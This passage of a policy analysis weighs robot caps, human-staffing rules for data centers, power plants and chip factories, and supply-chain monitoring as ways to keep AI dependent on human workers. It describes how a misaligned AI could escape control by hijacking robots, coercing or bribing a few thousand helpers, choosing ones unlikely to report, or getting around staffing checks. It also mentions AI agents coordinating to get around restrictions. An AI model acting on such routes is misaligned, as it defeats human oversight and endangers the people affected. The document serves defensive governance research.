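The strictest of these limits is close to the average pace of robot production today, so it would gain eight years without requiring anyone to build fewer robots than they do now. A fixed cap of a few million robots worldwide would be stronger. AI systems would need human workers for as long as the cap lasted, unless they learned to manage with fewer robots or found a substitute for them.

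### If the deal collapses

Plan A relies on the threat of destruction to hold the deal together. In the scenario, China builds its new data centers in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the other country could easily attack them. In the Forethought critique, Tom Davidson points out that robots and chip factories have to be just as exposed. Otherwise a country that had lost its data centers could use billions of robots to build new chip factories, which would soon supply new data centers. Each country's industrial zones must therefore be easy for its rival to destroy.

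Carrying out this threat would wreck most of the physical economy, and Davidson doubts that governments would do it. Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and the pressure to spare whole industries would be far greater. Destroying them might not help the cheated country either, since the cheater could have copied its best AI somewhere safe beforehand. To make the threat more believable, Davidson considers having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without waiting for human approval, but this would give AI control over a military decision when the aim is to keep people in control.

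Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that data centers left exposed like this might tempt a government to strike first, or to strike during a false alarm. Exposed factories could create the same temptation. The problem could well arise, since Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project itself estimates about a 48% chance that the deal will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

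Destroying the robots would immediately make human workers necessary again, but this would help people only if enough of them still knew how to do the work. Vermeer and colleagues warn that after an attack by hijacked robots, there might be too few trained people to repair essential services, because robots would have taken over many of their jobs.

### Limiting what robots can do

Vermeer and colleagues worry mainly about somebody hijacking robots that people already own. If millions of homes and businesses have capable robots, a hostile government or a misaligned AI might turn them into an army with one software update. In their example, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the roads. Such an attack could disrupt a third of America's container shipping.

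One proposal is for manufacturers to give a robot only the abilities its job requires. A robot that lifts nothing would not have hands, and a gardening robot would not be fast enough to hurt anyone it runs into. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less damage than a hacked humanoid. A robot with a small onboard processor also cannot run a large AI model, so it would be less useful to an attacker.

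Their suggested rules for mobile robots go further:

- **Control software.** The robot would use narrow AI suited to its task. General AI, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, could not run the robot, and could not write or install its software without direct human authorization and supervision.
- **Updates.** The robot would accept new software only while it was standing still and plugged into an authorized charging station.
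- **Radio.** The robot would ignore wireless signals from anyone except authorized controllers, who could steer it away from danger.
- **Shutdown.** A receiver would let people send the robot to a safe place and turn it off. Other signals would keep it away from sensitive sites.

If these rules worked, they might preserve more human leverage than Plan A's cap. An AI in a data center could not move into a robot or control one by radio. Robots could do the work their software covered, but people would have to handle most unusual repairs. Lee expects such odd jobs to keep people necessary for decades even without the rules, and the rules would make that more likely.

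The rules have large gaps, however. They are for mobile robots, so they would not cover an arm bolted to a factory floor. Vermeer and colleagues would also vary them by setting, with the strictest rules where a hijacked robot could do the most harm. A chip factory with few people in it might therefore seem safe for very capable robots, even though it is one of the places where human workers have the most leverage. Human approval of software also protects people only if the approvers understand the software, which would be hard if a very capable AI had written it.

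Vermeer and colleagues doubt that broad bans are desirable or practical, except for the most dangerous combinations, such as armed civilian robots with general AI. A ban needs wide agreement that it is necessary, and they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most cases. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because criminals could build forbidden robots, companies could obey the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose, and there could soon be too many robots to inspect.

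Some of these doubts also apply to a cap on numbers, but a cap has the advantage that any robot an inspector finds without a permit is a violation, whatever the robot is for. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan for atomic energy would have made unlicensed uranium mines illegal for the same reason. By contrast, an inspector who checks a robot's software today cannot be sure what the robot will be able to do after tomorrow's update. Physical limits, such as weak motors or missing hands, are easier to check because software cannot change them.

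### What counts as a robot

A cap on the number of robots must define what is being counted. Governments can compare AI chips by how many calculations they do each second, but robots have no equally natural measure. The AI Futures Project admits this in its research agenda for *Plan A*, and asks others to find a workable measure or design another way to limit growth.

The effect of a cap depends heavily on which machines count as robots. Epoch AI estimates that factories made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones. Adding robotic arms, four-legged robots and humanoids brings the total to about 50 million. If all of these counted, production at that rate would reach a cap of 80 million in less than two years. If only humanoids counted, the cap would be 5,000 times the number built in 2025, and companies could avoid it by putting two arms on a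 set of wheels.

Counting each robot equally would also reward companies for making each one do more. A company that had to pay $200,000 for a permit for each robot would rather buy one fast robot with four arms than two ordinary robots. The number of robots could stay below the cap while the work they did kept increasing.

Governments could instead limit a component. High-precision gearboxes are a natural candidate, since a humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them and they are currently the main limit on production. A rule based on gearboxes would exclude most robot vacuum cleaners and would count a four-armed robot as more than a two-armed one. But Epoch AI notes that these gearboxes are much easier to make than chips and need no clean rooms, so new suppliers could appear in many places. Better software can also make up for simpler hardware. The company Physical Intelligence has done precise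 work with basic grippers.

No definition of a robot would cover everything that can replace a worker. A conveyor belt with built-in tools may do the job of 20 people without looking like a robot. A cap also would not stop the self-copying microscopic machines that Cotra and Lee discuss. It would probably work best as one of several limits, alongside a direct count of how many people the AI industry still needs.

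### Dividing the cap between countries

A reviewer of Plan A predicts that the robot cap will be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. There is no obvious way to divide it between countries. Equal caps per person would allow China about four times as many robots as the United States. Caps based on the robots each country already had would preserve China's lead, and the United States would object. Equal caps per country would require China to give up much of its manufacturing advantage.

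The cap might also divide Americans, with Democrats wanting a strict limit to protect jobs and Republicans wanting a loose one to let the economy grow. The reviewer would therefore leave robots out of the main agreement and add them a year or two later, so that arguments about robots don't delay the limits on AI. However, waiting could make the cap harder to negotiate. The reviewer expects AI to cause large job losses by about 2031, before the scenario's cap in 2032, and Americans may then demand a limit that China has no interest in matching.

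There is a case for negotiating limits on AI and robots together, because the United States is ahead in AI and China is ahead in robots, so each has something to offer. In the scenario, America's share of the world's computing power falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%, according to Forethought. Friedman argues that Washington would refuse to let China catch up like this. A limit on Chinese robots might make that concession easier to accept. But the bargain would be fragile, because each country would be giving up what it was best at.

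Other countries might refuse to join. Astral Codex Ten expects them to accept in exchange for a share of the wealth, access to the best AI, and data centers on their own territory. It also thinks they could not do much with AI alone. Friedman replies that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union have their own interests and leverage and would bargain hard.

Robots would be harder to cap than chips. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, but Epoch AI notes that the makers of small attack drones for the war in Ukraine began in workshops and went on to produce more than 2 million a year. Humanoids are much harder to build than small drones, but many industrial countries could learn to make them. The best way to discourage these countries may be to deny them advanced AI, since a million robots would be far less useful without it. That would work only as long as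 nobody leaked or stole the AI and weaker AI could not run the robots well enough.

### The cost in lost growth

A cap that kept many useful robots from being built would make people poorer than they could have been. The permit price is a rough measure of this loss. If a company will pay $200,000 for permission to use one more robot, it expects that robot to earn at least $200,000 more than it costs to buy and run.

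Companies might pay much more than that. The $30,000 robot in Binder's calculation earns about $5,000 a week, so even with a $200,000 permit it would pay for itself in less than 11 months. The reviewer who doubts that countries can agree on a cap also thinks $200,000 is too low, given everything else the scenario assumes. A strict cap would make permits scarcer and even more expensive, which would give companies a stronger reason to cheat or lobby for a higher limit.

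The AI Futures Project replies that the limits would still allow extraordinary growth. In its model, according to a footnote in the scenario, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s with the limits on AI and robots, and would rise further without them. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. He argued that people need to avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the benefits.

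This is a good defense of a loose cap, but a cap strict enough to preserve human leverage would mean giving up much more. If the number of robots doubled only every three years, it would grow about tenfold in a decade, compared with about a thousandfold if it doubled every year. People would give up most of an industrial explosion, including whatever medicines and clean energy it might bring, to gain several more years in which AI systems needed them. That could still be worthwhile if it prevented a takeover, but many voters would find it hard to accept.

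Critics who expect slow progress have less reason to object to a limit on robot growth. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to start, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. If robots spread as slowly as Lee expects, companies would never reach a limit of one doubling a year, and it would cost them little beyond paperwork. The limit would cost the most if robots spread quickly, which is also when the danger would be greatest, so governments could adopt it before they knew who was right.

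### Catching up after the limits end

A temporary cap might only delay a robot buildup. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo imagines companies converting every car factory to make robots, with superintelligent AI in a data center controlling the welding and assembly machines. Alternatively, AI could talk unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. The first country to build such an economy would gain huge economic and military advantages, so governments would face great pressure to race as soon as a cap ended.

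Suppose a treaty holds the world at 2 million robots from early 2032 until early 2040. AI keeps improving, and by 2040 it can double the number of robots every three months instead of every year. The world would then reach 32 million robots in one year instead of four. If putting the robots to work took two more years, the window would close in early 2043, five years later than without a treaty. If companies had prepared during the treaty and could put the robots to work at once, the window would close in early 2041, and the eight-year treaty would have delayed it by three years.

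The catch-up would therefore undo much, but not all, of the delay. It would also make the last part of the window more dangerous, because a 16-fold rise in one year would give people little time to notice a problem and respond, especially if rival countries were racing.

This problem is worse for limits on AI itself. Plan A holds back AI software while companies keep adding computing power, which Davidson compares to stacking dry tinder beside a fire. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make runaway AI improvement about five times faster. By that estimate, a process that would have taken a year in 2030 might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. A country could also start using forbidden software almost immediately, but it would have to build any extra robots first.

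Billions of existing robots would also be a risk, because they could quickly build more factories and data centers. A loose cap like Plan A's lets their number grow, while a strict one keeps it small. Davidson argues similarly for limiting computing power first, because governments can always allow more machines later but will find it very hard to destroy valuable ones that people have come to rely on. The same reasoning favors starting with a strict robot cap and raising it gradually as safety work succeeds.

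### Smarter AI with few bodies

If AI itself kept improving, a cap on robots would postpone the date when AI systems could manage without people, but not the date when they could get people to do what they wanted. It might even bring that second date closer.

A cap on robots would give companies more reason to use people as substitutes, which would make AI-directed labor more common and better paid. Tens of millions of people might get used to taking instructions from AI systems all day without understanding the larger project. AI would still depend on human workers, but the workers would be less able to tell when they ought to refuse. A misaligned AI that had directed them for ten years would know a lot about how to keep them cooperative.

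A superintelligent AI with few robots would also have more time to look for alternatives. It might design better microscopic machines, learn to run on much less hardware, or persuade a government to raise the cap.

A shortage of robots would still be useful if an AI could not yet command enough people. The AI would have to wait, and during those years researchers could study, correct or replace it. If it were about as capable as the best human experts, it might also do a lot of alignment research for them. The benefit shrinks as AI becomes more persuasive, so a cap on robots helps most when governments also stop AI from going far beyond human ability. Plan A combines the two. If governments can manage only one, slowing AI is probably more valuable, because it delays both AI's ability to do without people and its ability to control them.

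It may also matter whether advanced AI or capable robots come first. Advanced AI has to win people's cooperation when there are very few robots. Vermeer and colleagues worry about advanced AI arriving in a world already full of capable robots, where it may only need to hijack them. So even a government that could not slow AI would have some reason to limit general-purpose robots, or at least to stop AI systems from taking control of them remotely.

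### What governments are doing

The two governments that would have to agree on a cap have mostly been promoting robots. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, write that Beijing believes true dominance in AI will come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world. According to Vermeer and colleagues, China has treated humanoids as a key area of technological competition and set a goal of building a world-class humanoid industry by 2025. In November 2025, China's economic planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making humanoids, many of them very similar. The agency was worried about a bubble and wasted investment, and did not propose limiting the number of robots for safety.

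American policy has also favored growth. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told officials to work with companies on supply problems in American robot and drone manufacturing. Two months later, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots and industrial machinery threatened national security, and that investigation could lead to tariffs. Tariffs might temporarily slow the spread of robots in the United States, but their purpose would be to get more robots built there.

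Even Vermeer and colleagues, who fear an uprising of hijacked robots, suggest the United States consider building up its own robot industry because they think a world that relied on Chinese robots would be more dangerous. They also want new institutions to set safety rules, and say governments should start now, while designs are still easy and cheap to change. The two aims are compatible if American companies build safer robots, but each new factory also adds workers, investors and towns with a reason to oppose a cap.

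## Slowing the automation of data centers, power plants and chip factories

Governments could slow automation only at the sites AI needs, instead of limiting robots everywhere. People often confuse this with the more popular policy of building fewer data centers.

Banning new data centers and limiting automation in them can have opposite effects on human leverage. Suppose a country has ten large data centers, each with 250 permanent workers. A ban on new sites keeps the number at ten, but if robots then take over 90% of the work, the sites need only 250 people in total instead of 2,500. If the country instead allows ten more sites but ensures that each still needs its full staff, the total rises to 5,000. The ban leaves the country with less AI, which may be good for other reasons, but that AI is closer to running without people.

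### How many people a data center needs

Building a data center takes far more labor than running it. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimates the on-site work in person-years, each equal to one person working for a year. For a site that uses one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, the estimates give these totals:

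| Work | Person-years per megawatt | Person-years for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Building the data center | 5 | 5,000 |
| Building the power plants | 6 | 6,000 |
| Building transmission lines | 0.05 | 50 |
| All construction | 11.05 | 11,050 |
| Running the data center for one year | About 0.25 | About 250 |

If construction took two years, about 5,500 people would be at work at any time. Electricians alone would work 1.8 million hours. These figures exclude the people who make the chips, turbines and transformers elsewhere.

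The last row is a rough estimate based on Meta's promise of at least 500 permanent jobs when it announced a data center of about two gigawatts in Louisiana in December 2024. At that rate, building a data center takes as much work as running it for 20 years. Chip factories need many more permanent staff. TSMC expected its first three in Arizona to employ about 6,000 people.

Construction workers could therefore stop AI from expanding by all quitting, but existing data centers would keep running. The technicians inside have more power over AI that is already running, but there are few of them. In CSIS's highest scenario, the United States adds 50 gigawatts of generation by 2030. If all of it went to data centers staffed like Meta's, about 12,500 people could run them. That is uncomfortably close to the few thousand helpers an AI might be able to bribe or coerce. Most human leverage lies further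 up the supply chain. The American energy sector employed about 8.5 million people in 2024, though most of those jobs do not exist to serve AI.

### Why companies want robots

Companies have trouble finding enough people to build and maintain all this. *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can't be vibe-coded away* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Goldman Sachs estimated the United States would need about 760,000 more power and grid workers by 2030. Of these, 207,000 would do specialized grid work that takes three to four years to learn. By August the bank's figure was about 500,000, according to *Goldman Sachs says America's energy sector will need 500,000 more workers* (Burleigh, 2026). Too few people are being trained to meet either estimate. About 45,000 people started energy apprenticeships in 2024, and Goldman thinks the industry needs 65,000 a year.

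Avoiding delay is a stronger motive for automation than saving on wages. CSIS notes that labor is a fairly small part of a data center's cost, but a finished building that sits idle for lack of electricians can tie up hundreds of millions of dollars. A company in that position might buy a robot even if it cost more than an electrician.

A big buyer can adopt robots quickly. State Grid, China's largest power company, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion), according to unnamed sources in Li's *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*. One source said the grid suits robots because it has strong demand for labor, ample money and a controlled environment.

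| Type of robot | Number | Budget per robot | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5,000 | 300,000 yuan | Inspecting substations and power lines |
| Two-armed | 3,000 | 600,000 yuan | Handling equipment and responding to faults |
| Humanoid | 500 | 5 million yuan | Working on live power lines |

A human inspector costs about 300,000 yuan a year, so a four-legged robot that replaced one would pay for itself in a year, ignoring running costs. A humanoid would take almost 17 years, so State Grid is presumably buying humanoids to keep people away from live wires, or to learn how to use the robots.

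China has about 100,000 substations, so 5,000 inspection robots would be enough for only one substation in 20. But State Grid wants robots to cover more than 80% of the work in key regions by 2027, and Chinese utilities aim for mostly autonomous operations by 2030. Drone inspection is further along. One company in Guangdong flies more than 10,000 inspection drones on about 500,000 missions a year, according to Li (2026) in China Daily. However, finding a fault is much easier than fixing it, and repair crews have more work when drones find more faults.

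### What robots did in 2026

Robots in American data centers are mostly still learning single tasks. Meta is testing three manufacturers' robots, which swap network cables, restart servers, reseat hardware and cut power to equipment, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). One worker guessed that a good cable-swapping robot could replace up to 80% of some workloads, but the technology site tbreak notes that this is not Meta's forecast.

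Cables are hard for robots to handle because they bend, tangle and hide the part that needs attention. Microsoft's *CRAFT* team has built a robot that can remove and replace every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 chips. In another experiment, one arm pushes cables aside with a tool like a chopstick while a second arm plugs in the part. The team aims to fully automate data centers, but Microsoft researchers have written that running a whole data center this way is "many years away".

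Other robots do heavy or dull jobs. According to Data Center Dynamics, Google has discussed using them to move racks and repair equipment, and is particularly interested in racks of GPUs, which are much heavier than ordinary ones. Four-legged robots made by Boston Dynamics patrol some sites. The company told Business Insider that interest from data centers had risen sharply (Fortune, 2026).

Amazon uses robots to process old data center hardware, which extends its useful life by one to two years, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026). If robots could do the same for GPUs, AI systems would need to replace only about 11–17% of their chips each year instead of 14–20%. That would give people who make chips less leverage, even if robots never worked in chip factories.

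The toolmaker DeWalt and August Robotics have tested a robot that drills holes in floors. According to the companies' figures in Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations*, it drilled more than 90,000 holes up to ten times faster than usual methods and saved about 80 weeks across ten data center construction projects. About eight weeks per project is a large saving for one task, but electricians, pipefitters and welders still have to do their own work after the holes are drilled.

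Chip factories automated much of their routine work long ago. In a modern plant, vehicles on overhead tracks carry silicon wafers between machines, and software routes each batch. TSMC still expected to need about 2,000 people for each Arizona factory, which supports Lee's view that people can remain necessary long after machines take over routine work.

### Data centers that nobody can visit

Some companies want to put data centers in orbit, where no technician can reach them. Google's Project Suncatcher would put AI chips on solar-powered satellites. In January 2026 SpaceX asked US regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers.

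AI in orbit would not need coal deliveries, cooling water or somebody to repair the local power lines. But without robots to service them, broken satellites would go unrepaired. At the failure rates given earlier for IBM's clusters, half the chips in a fleet would fail within one to three years. Radiation could increase these losses, though spare parts on board could make up for some of them. Owners would need a steady supply of replacements. If SpaceX reached a million satellites and each lasted five years, it would have to build and launch 200,000 a year to maintain that number.

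Orbital data centers would therefore depend less on technicians and grid workers, and more on the people who make chips, satellites and rockets. Overall, this would probably reduce human leverage. If workers stopped maintaining the power supply of a data center on Earth, it could start to fail within days or weeks. If they stopped launching satellites, the AI already in orbit might keep running for years, although it could not grow. Repair robots would let it run longer, though a large fleet would still need some technical staff.

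### Moratoriums and the superintelligence ban

The main American proposals would restrict data centers or AI itself, not the use of robots to run them.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Its sponsors' main aims |
|---|---|---|
| Federal moratorium bill, March 2026 | Building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country | Safe AI, a share of the gains for workers, lower power bills and a cleaner environment |
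| New York legislature's bill, June 2026 | State permits for data centers above 20 megawatts, for one year | Time to study their effects and write rules |
| New York governor's order, July 2026 | State environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, until a study is finished | Protecting the environment and the power grid |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Developing or deploying superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | Preventing AI that people cannot control |

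U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the federal moratorium bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would apply to any data center that develops or runs AI models at scale, and to others above 20 megawatts that have very powerful server racks or liquid cooling. Work would have to stop even at half-built sites. It could resume only after Congress expressly ended the moratorium and passed laws requiring, among other things, federal approval of new AI products, policies to prevent job losses, and local consent for data centers.

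One of those laws would have to require new data centers to create union jobs with good pay and apprenticeships. The bill doesn't set a number of jobs, so a nearly automated site with ten union technicians might comply. The freeze on upgrades might conceivably stop owners from installing robots in existing data centers. But the bill defines a data center as buildings, equipment and other "stationary items", so a lawyer could argue that the definition doesn't cover robots on wheels. It also seems to leave out satellites. The most useful provision for human leverage is probably a rule that the government publish the number of temporary and permanent jobs at each data center every quarter, so people could see whether the staff was shrinking.

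States and towns have gone further than Congress. By August 2026 lawmakers in at least 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, and more than 100 local governments had passed bans or restrictions, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Together they had blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion of projects. Texas stopped connecting new data centers to the grid pending an audit. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban. Most of the state bills concern new construction, but one in Wisconsin would stop existing data centers from operating, according to the Rockefeller Institute.

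Maine's governor vetoed a data center moratorium in April (Built In, *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*). New York then became the first state to impose one. Governor Kathy Hochul expects her order to last about a year, but it has no fixed end date (Foley & Lardner, 2026). The legislature's broader bill was still awaiting her decision in early September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). In May, nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers were waiting for grid connections in New York (DLA Piper, 2026, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*). By CSIS's estimate, building them all would take about 60,000 person-years of work, not counting the power plants. Some of the electricians who would do this work could build data centers in other states instead.

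A moratorium could still affect the window indirectly. Fewer chips might slow AI research and delay AI that can run robots well. Fewer construction sites would also ease the shortage of electricians, which is one reason to automate their work. But scarce data centers would be more valuable, so their owners would have more reason to install robots that keep them running. It is hard to guess whether the window would end up longer or shorter.

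Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, cites recent cases of AI systems breaking into other companies' computers, including one in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to get around restrictions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would look for dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of forbidden systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

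The summary has no rules about construction or staffing, but the ban might preserve more human leverage than a moratorium on data centers, because it would hold back both AI that can run robots well and AI that can command human workers. But its definition of forbidden AI is so broad that it might cover some existing models. The ban would also forbid the expert-level AI that Plan A relies on for alignment research. Daniel Castro, president of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, called the ban "a profound mistake" that could delay medical breakthroughs and raise costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Those losses would be real, but whether they are too great depends mostly on how dangerous the forbidden AI would be, which Castro's argument about benefits doesn't settle.

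### Requiring sites to need people

A policy to preserve human leverage over AI would require critical sites to keep people in essential jobs. Regulators already have staffing rules for safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets a minimum number of licensed operators for nuclear plants, and in 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration required at least two crew members on most trains. Regulators can loosen these rules as technology changes. For example, the nuclear regulator accepted a plan for three operators to run up to 12 of NuScale's small reactors from one control room.

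Congress could pass a staffing rule for data centers, or states could make it a condition of their permits. Pennsylvania already requires developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure and get local consent. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so the most useful rule for chip factories would have to come from Taiwan's government.

Keeping people in operating jobs would be cheap. CSIS puts the pay of electricians with data center experience at $80,000–$120,000 a year. At $100,000 each, 250 workers would cost $25 million a year in wages, at a site that costs tens of billions of dollars to build. Keeping people in construction jobs would cost more. At the same pay, the 11,050 person-years needed to build a one-gigawatt site would cost about $1.1 billion. If robots could do half the work for almost nothing, a rule against using them would cost about $550 million, plus the cost of any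 delay.

Besides the expense of wages, requiring a data center to use people might make it fail more often, because human error contributes to most data center outages. Some of the work is also dangerous. Chinese officials expect robots to cut exposure to high-risk work on the grid by more than 90%. It would be cruel to make people repair live power lines just to keep AI dependent on humans, so a sensible rule would exempt such work.

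The biggest weakness of a staffing rule is that companies could obey it without needing the people they employ. If the law required 250 employees, a company could count guards and cleaners, or pay technicians to watch robots work. A person might approve each repair by clicking a button without understanding what the AI planned to do. Owners could also split a large site into several small ones, each too small for the rule to apply.

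Inspectors could run two tests. In the first, they would switch off the robots for a week to see whether the staff could still run the site. This would show whether people had kept their skills, but not whether the site could run without them. In the second, they would send the staff away from an isolated part of the site, leave the robots on and record how long that part kept running. If it ran for a year, having 250 people on the payroll would provide very little leverage.

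Preserving many difficult human jobs, such as servicing chipmaking machines and repairing the grid, would mean that an AI had to solve many different problems before it could manage without people. This would be safer than a law that kept one essential task out of robots' reach, such as resetting a breaker behind a locked door, because an AI with capable robots might cut the lock. It would also involve more people in more places and be harder to fake, but it would cost much more than staffing a data center.

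### Moving abroad and paying more for power

Companies might respond to American restrictions by building elsewhere, and a moratorium gives them a strong reason to do so because they cannot build at home at any price. Sanders' bill would therefore ban the export of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without similar laws. The ban could slow the move abroad, since many countries depend on American chip designs, but much of the manufacturing is in Asia, and China is developing its own chips. It might also lead other countries to make their own hardware sooner.

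Companies would have little reason to build abroad to avoid an operating rule that cost $25 million a year per gigawatt, since a new site needs land, power and permission wherever it is. A strict rule against construction robots would give them more reason to go, especially if foreign sites could open a year earlier.

But even if no company moved abroad, a model that depended on 250 technicians in Ohio could be copied to a country where robots did the same work. AI would then depend on people only as much as it did in the least-staffed country with enough chips. This is a serious problem for any national rule, though less so at first, because a stolen or escaped model would need a great deal of computing power to operate at its previous scale.

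A rule requiring more human work on the grid could also raise power prices. Goldman expects American data centers to be 45 gigawatts short of the power they need by 2028. If utilities could not use robots to build and repair lines, they might add capacity more slowly, and households would pay more as they competed with data centers for electricity. A moratorium on data centers would instead lower prices by reducing demand.

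Governments could limit the effect on prices by letting robots help with new construction and reserving only certain maintenance jobs for people. They could also train more electricians, as CSIS recommends, but an apprenticeship takes four to five years. Someone who started in December 2026 would finish around 2031, after the shortest plausible window had closed but well before 2038, the middle estimate for when it closes.

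## Monitoring physical infrastructure for signs of AI self-sufficiency

Robot caps and staffing rules work only if somebody knows how much AI systems still depend on people. When Cotra and Lee discussed self-sufficient AI, Cotra wanted to use her map of the AI supply chain to estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She guessed that tens of millions of people are still needed, and Lee thought that even a largely automated economy might need anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions.

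Even a rough estimate of how many people an AI needs would be useful, because the order of magnitude matters most. If an AI needs 100,000 people, and one in a hundred refuses to help and tells somebody, there would be 1,000 warnings from mines, ports and factories all over the world. If it needs only 1,000 people, the same rate gives ten warnings, and the AI can choose helpers who are unlikely to talk.

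### Counting the people AI needs

A count of the human work that AI depends on would start with a list of sites, from data centers and power plants back to chip factories and mines. At each site, observers would record which tasks no machine can do, how many hours those tasks take, and how long the site would run if nobody did them. They would then identify the jobs that are hardest to fill, and repeat the count at least once a year.

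The table describes an imaginary one-gigawatt data center with a gas power plant next door. The numbers are illustrative, though the 250 people at the data center match the earlier estimate based on Meta's plans. The last column is the hours divided by a 40-hour week, with a minimum of five people wherever somebody must always be available, because a week has 168 hours.

| Job | People employed | Weekly hours of work that no machine can do | Fewest people needed |
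|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing servers and cables | 120 | 1,600 | 40 |
| Maintaining the cooling system | 50 | 600 | 15 |
| Repairing high-voltage equipment | 30 | 80 | 5 |
| Guarding, cleaning and managing | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Running and repairing the power plant | 40 | 480 | 12 |
| Maintaining the gas pipeline and power lines | 60 | 800 | 20 |
| Total | 350 | 3,560 | 92 |

The minimum human workforce for this site is 92, about a quarter of the people who work there. If robots learned to do 90% of the work on servers and cables, that work would need five people instead of 40, and the minimum would fall to 57. But ordinary employment statistics would show no change if the company kept all its technicians.

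The jobs that are hardest to fill may employ only a few people. If the site could run for only two months without its five high-voltage electricians, and training a new one took three years, the electricians would have more leverage than 40 server technicians whom the company could replace in weeks.

Any such count of people also needs a time period. The site might run for a day or two with nobody there, but to run for ten years it would need new chips. If it had 500,000 GPUs and replaced 14–20% of them a year, it would need 70,000–100,000 new ones each year, and the people who make them would belong in the count. Counting these people again for every data center would make the total far too high, because one chip factory supplies many sites.

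Managers who know what their staff do may still not know what the machines could do if the staff left. The test proposed earlier for staffing rules, in which inspectors send people away from part of a site, would help them find out.

### What inspectors could watch

Large new factories are easy to see from space. Epoch AI estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take around 110 million square feet of factory space, about as much as 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Building the factories would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000–120,000.

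Car factories converted to make robots would be harder to spot. Ford switched a plant in Louisville from gasoline to electric vehicles in 8–10 months, and a similar switch to robots might not change how the roof and parking lot look. Orders for parts would be a better clue. The humanoid in Epoch AI's parts list contains six planetary gearboxes, and the world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year. Building ten million humanoids in a year would take 60 million, so suppliers would have to expand production 20-fold before the robots appeared.

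Advanced chips are easier to track than robots because only a few factories make them. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would put auditors in those factories, trace older chips through sales records, and move almost all of them to licensed data centers that both countries could inspect. The AI Futures Project thinks this would find 98.5% of existing chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China might secretly divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence. The median estimate equals 1.5 million H100s.

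That many hidden chips could train dangerous AI, but they would not make it self-sufficient. If 14–20% of them wore out each year, the project would need the equivalent of 210,000–300,000 new H100s annually. The project would have to smuggle them out of an audited factory or build its own factory. Monitoring chip factories is therefore more useful for detecting self-sufficiency than for detecting a secret training run.

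*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centers immediately if governments let them in. Devices that can reveal what a data center is computing without exposing its secrets would take another year or two to develop, according to Astral Codex Ten. Robots would be harder to inspect, especially military ones, which an army is unlikely to let a rival examine. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, predicts that countries could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but it describes severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons.

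Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would combine many sources of information, including power consumption, supply-chain records, intelligence and whistleblowers. *Article X*, part of a draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would require the host country to let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours if a majority of the treaty's Executive Council approved an inspection. Officials could meanwhile watch the site and search anyone who left. Employees and suppliers who reported violations would get protection from retaliation, and asylum if they needed it.

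These powers have limits. Scher and colleagues would start the council with only the United States and China as members. A majority would require both votes, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The treaty also allows only 20 of these inspections per country each year. China has more than 150 companies making humanoids, so visiting each once would take over seven years. The inspections would suit a suspicious site much better than a routine count. They are also meant to find forbidden AI work, so an inspector would need a new mandate to ask how many people a power plant could do without.

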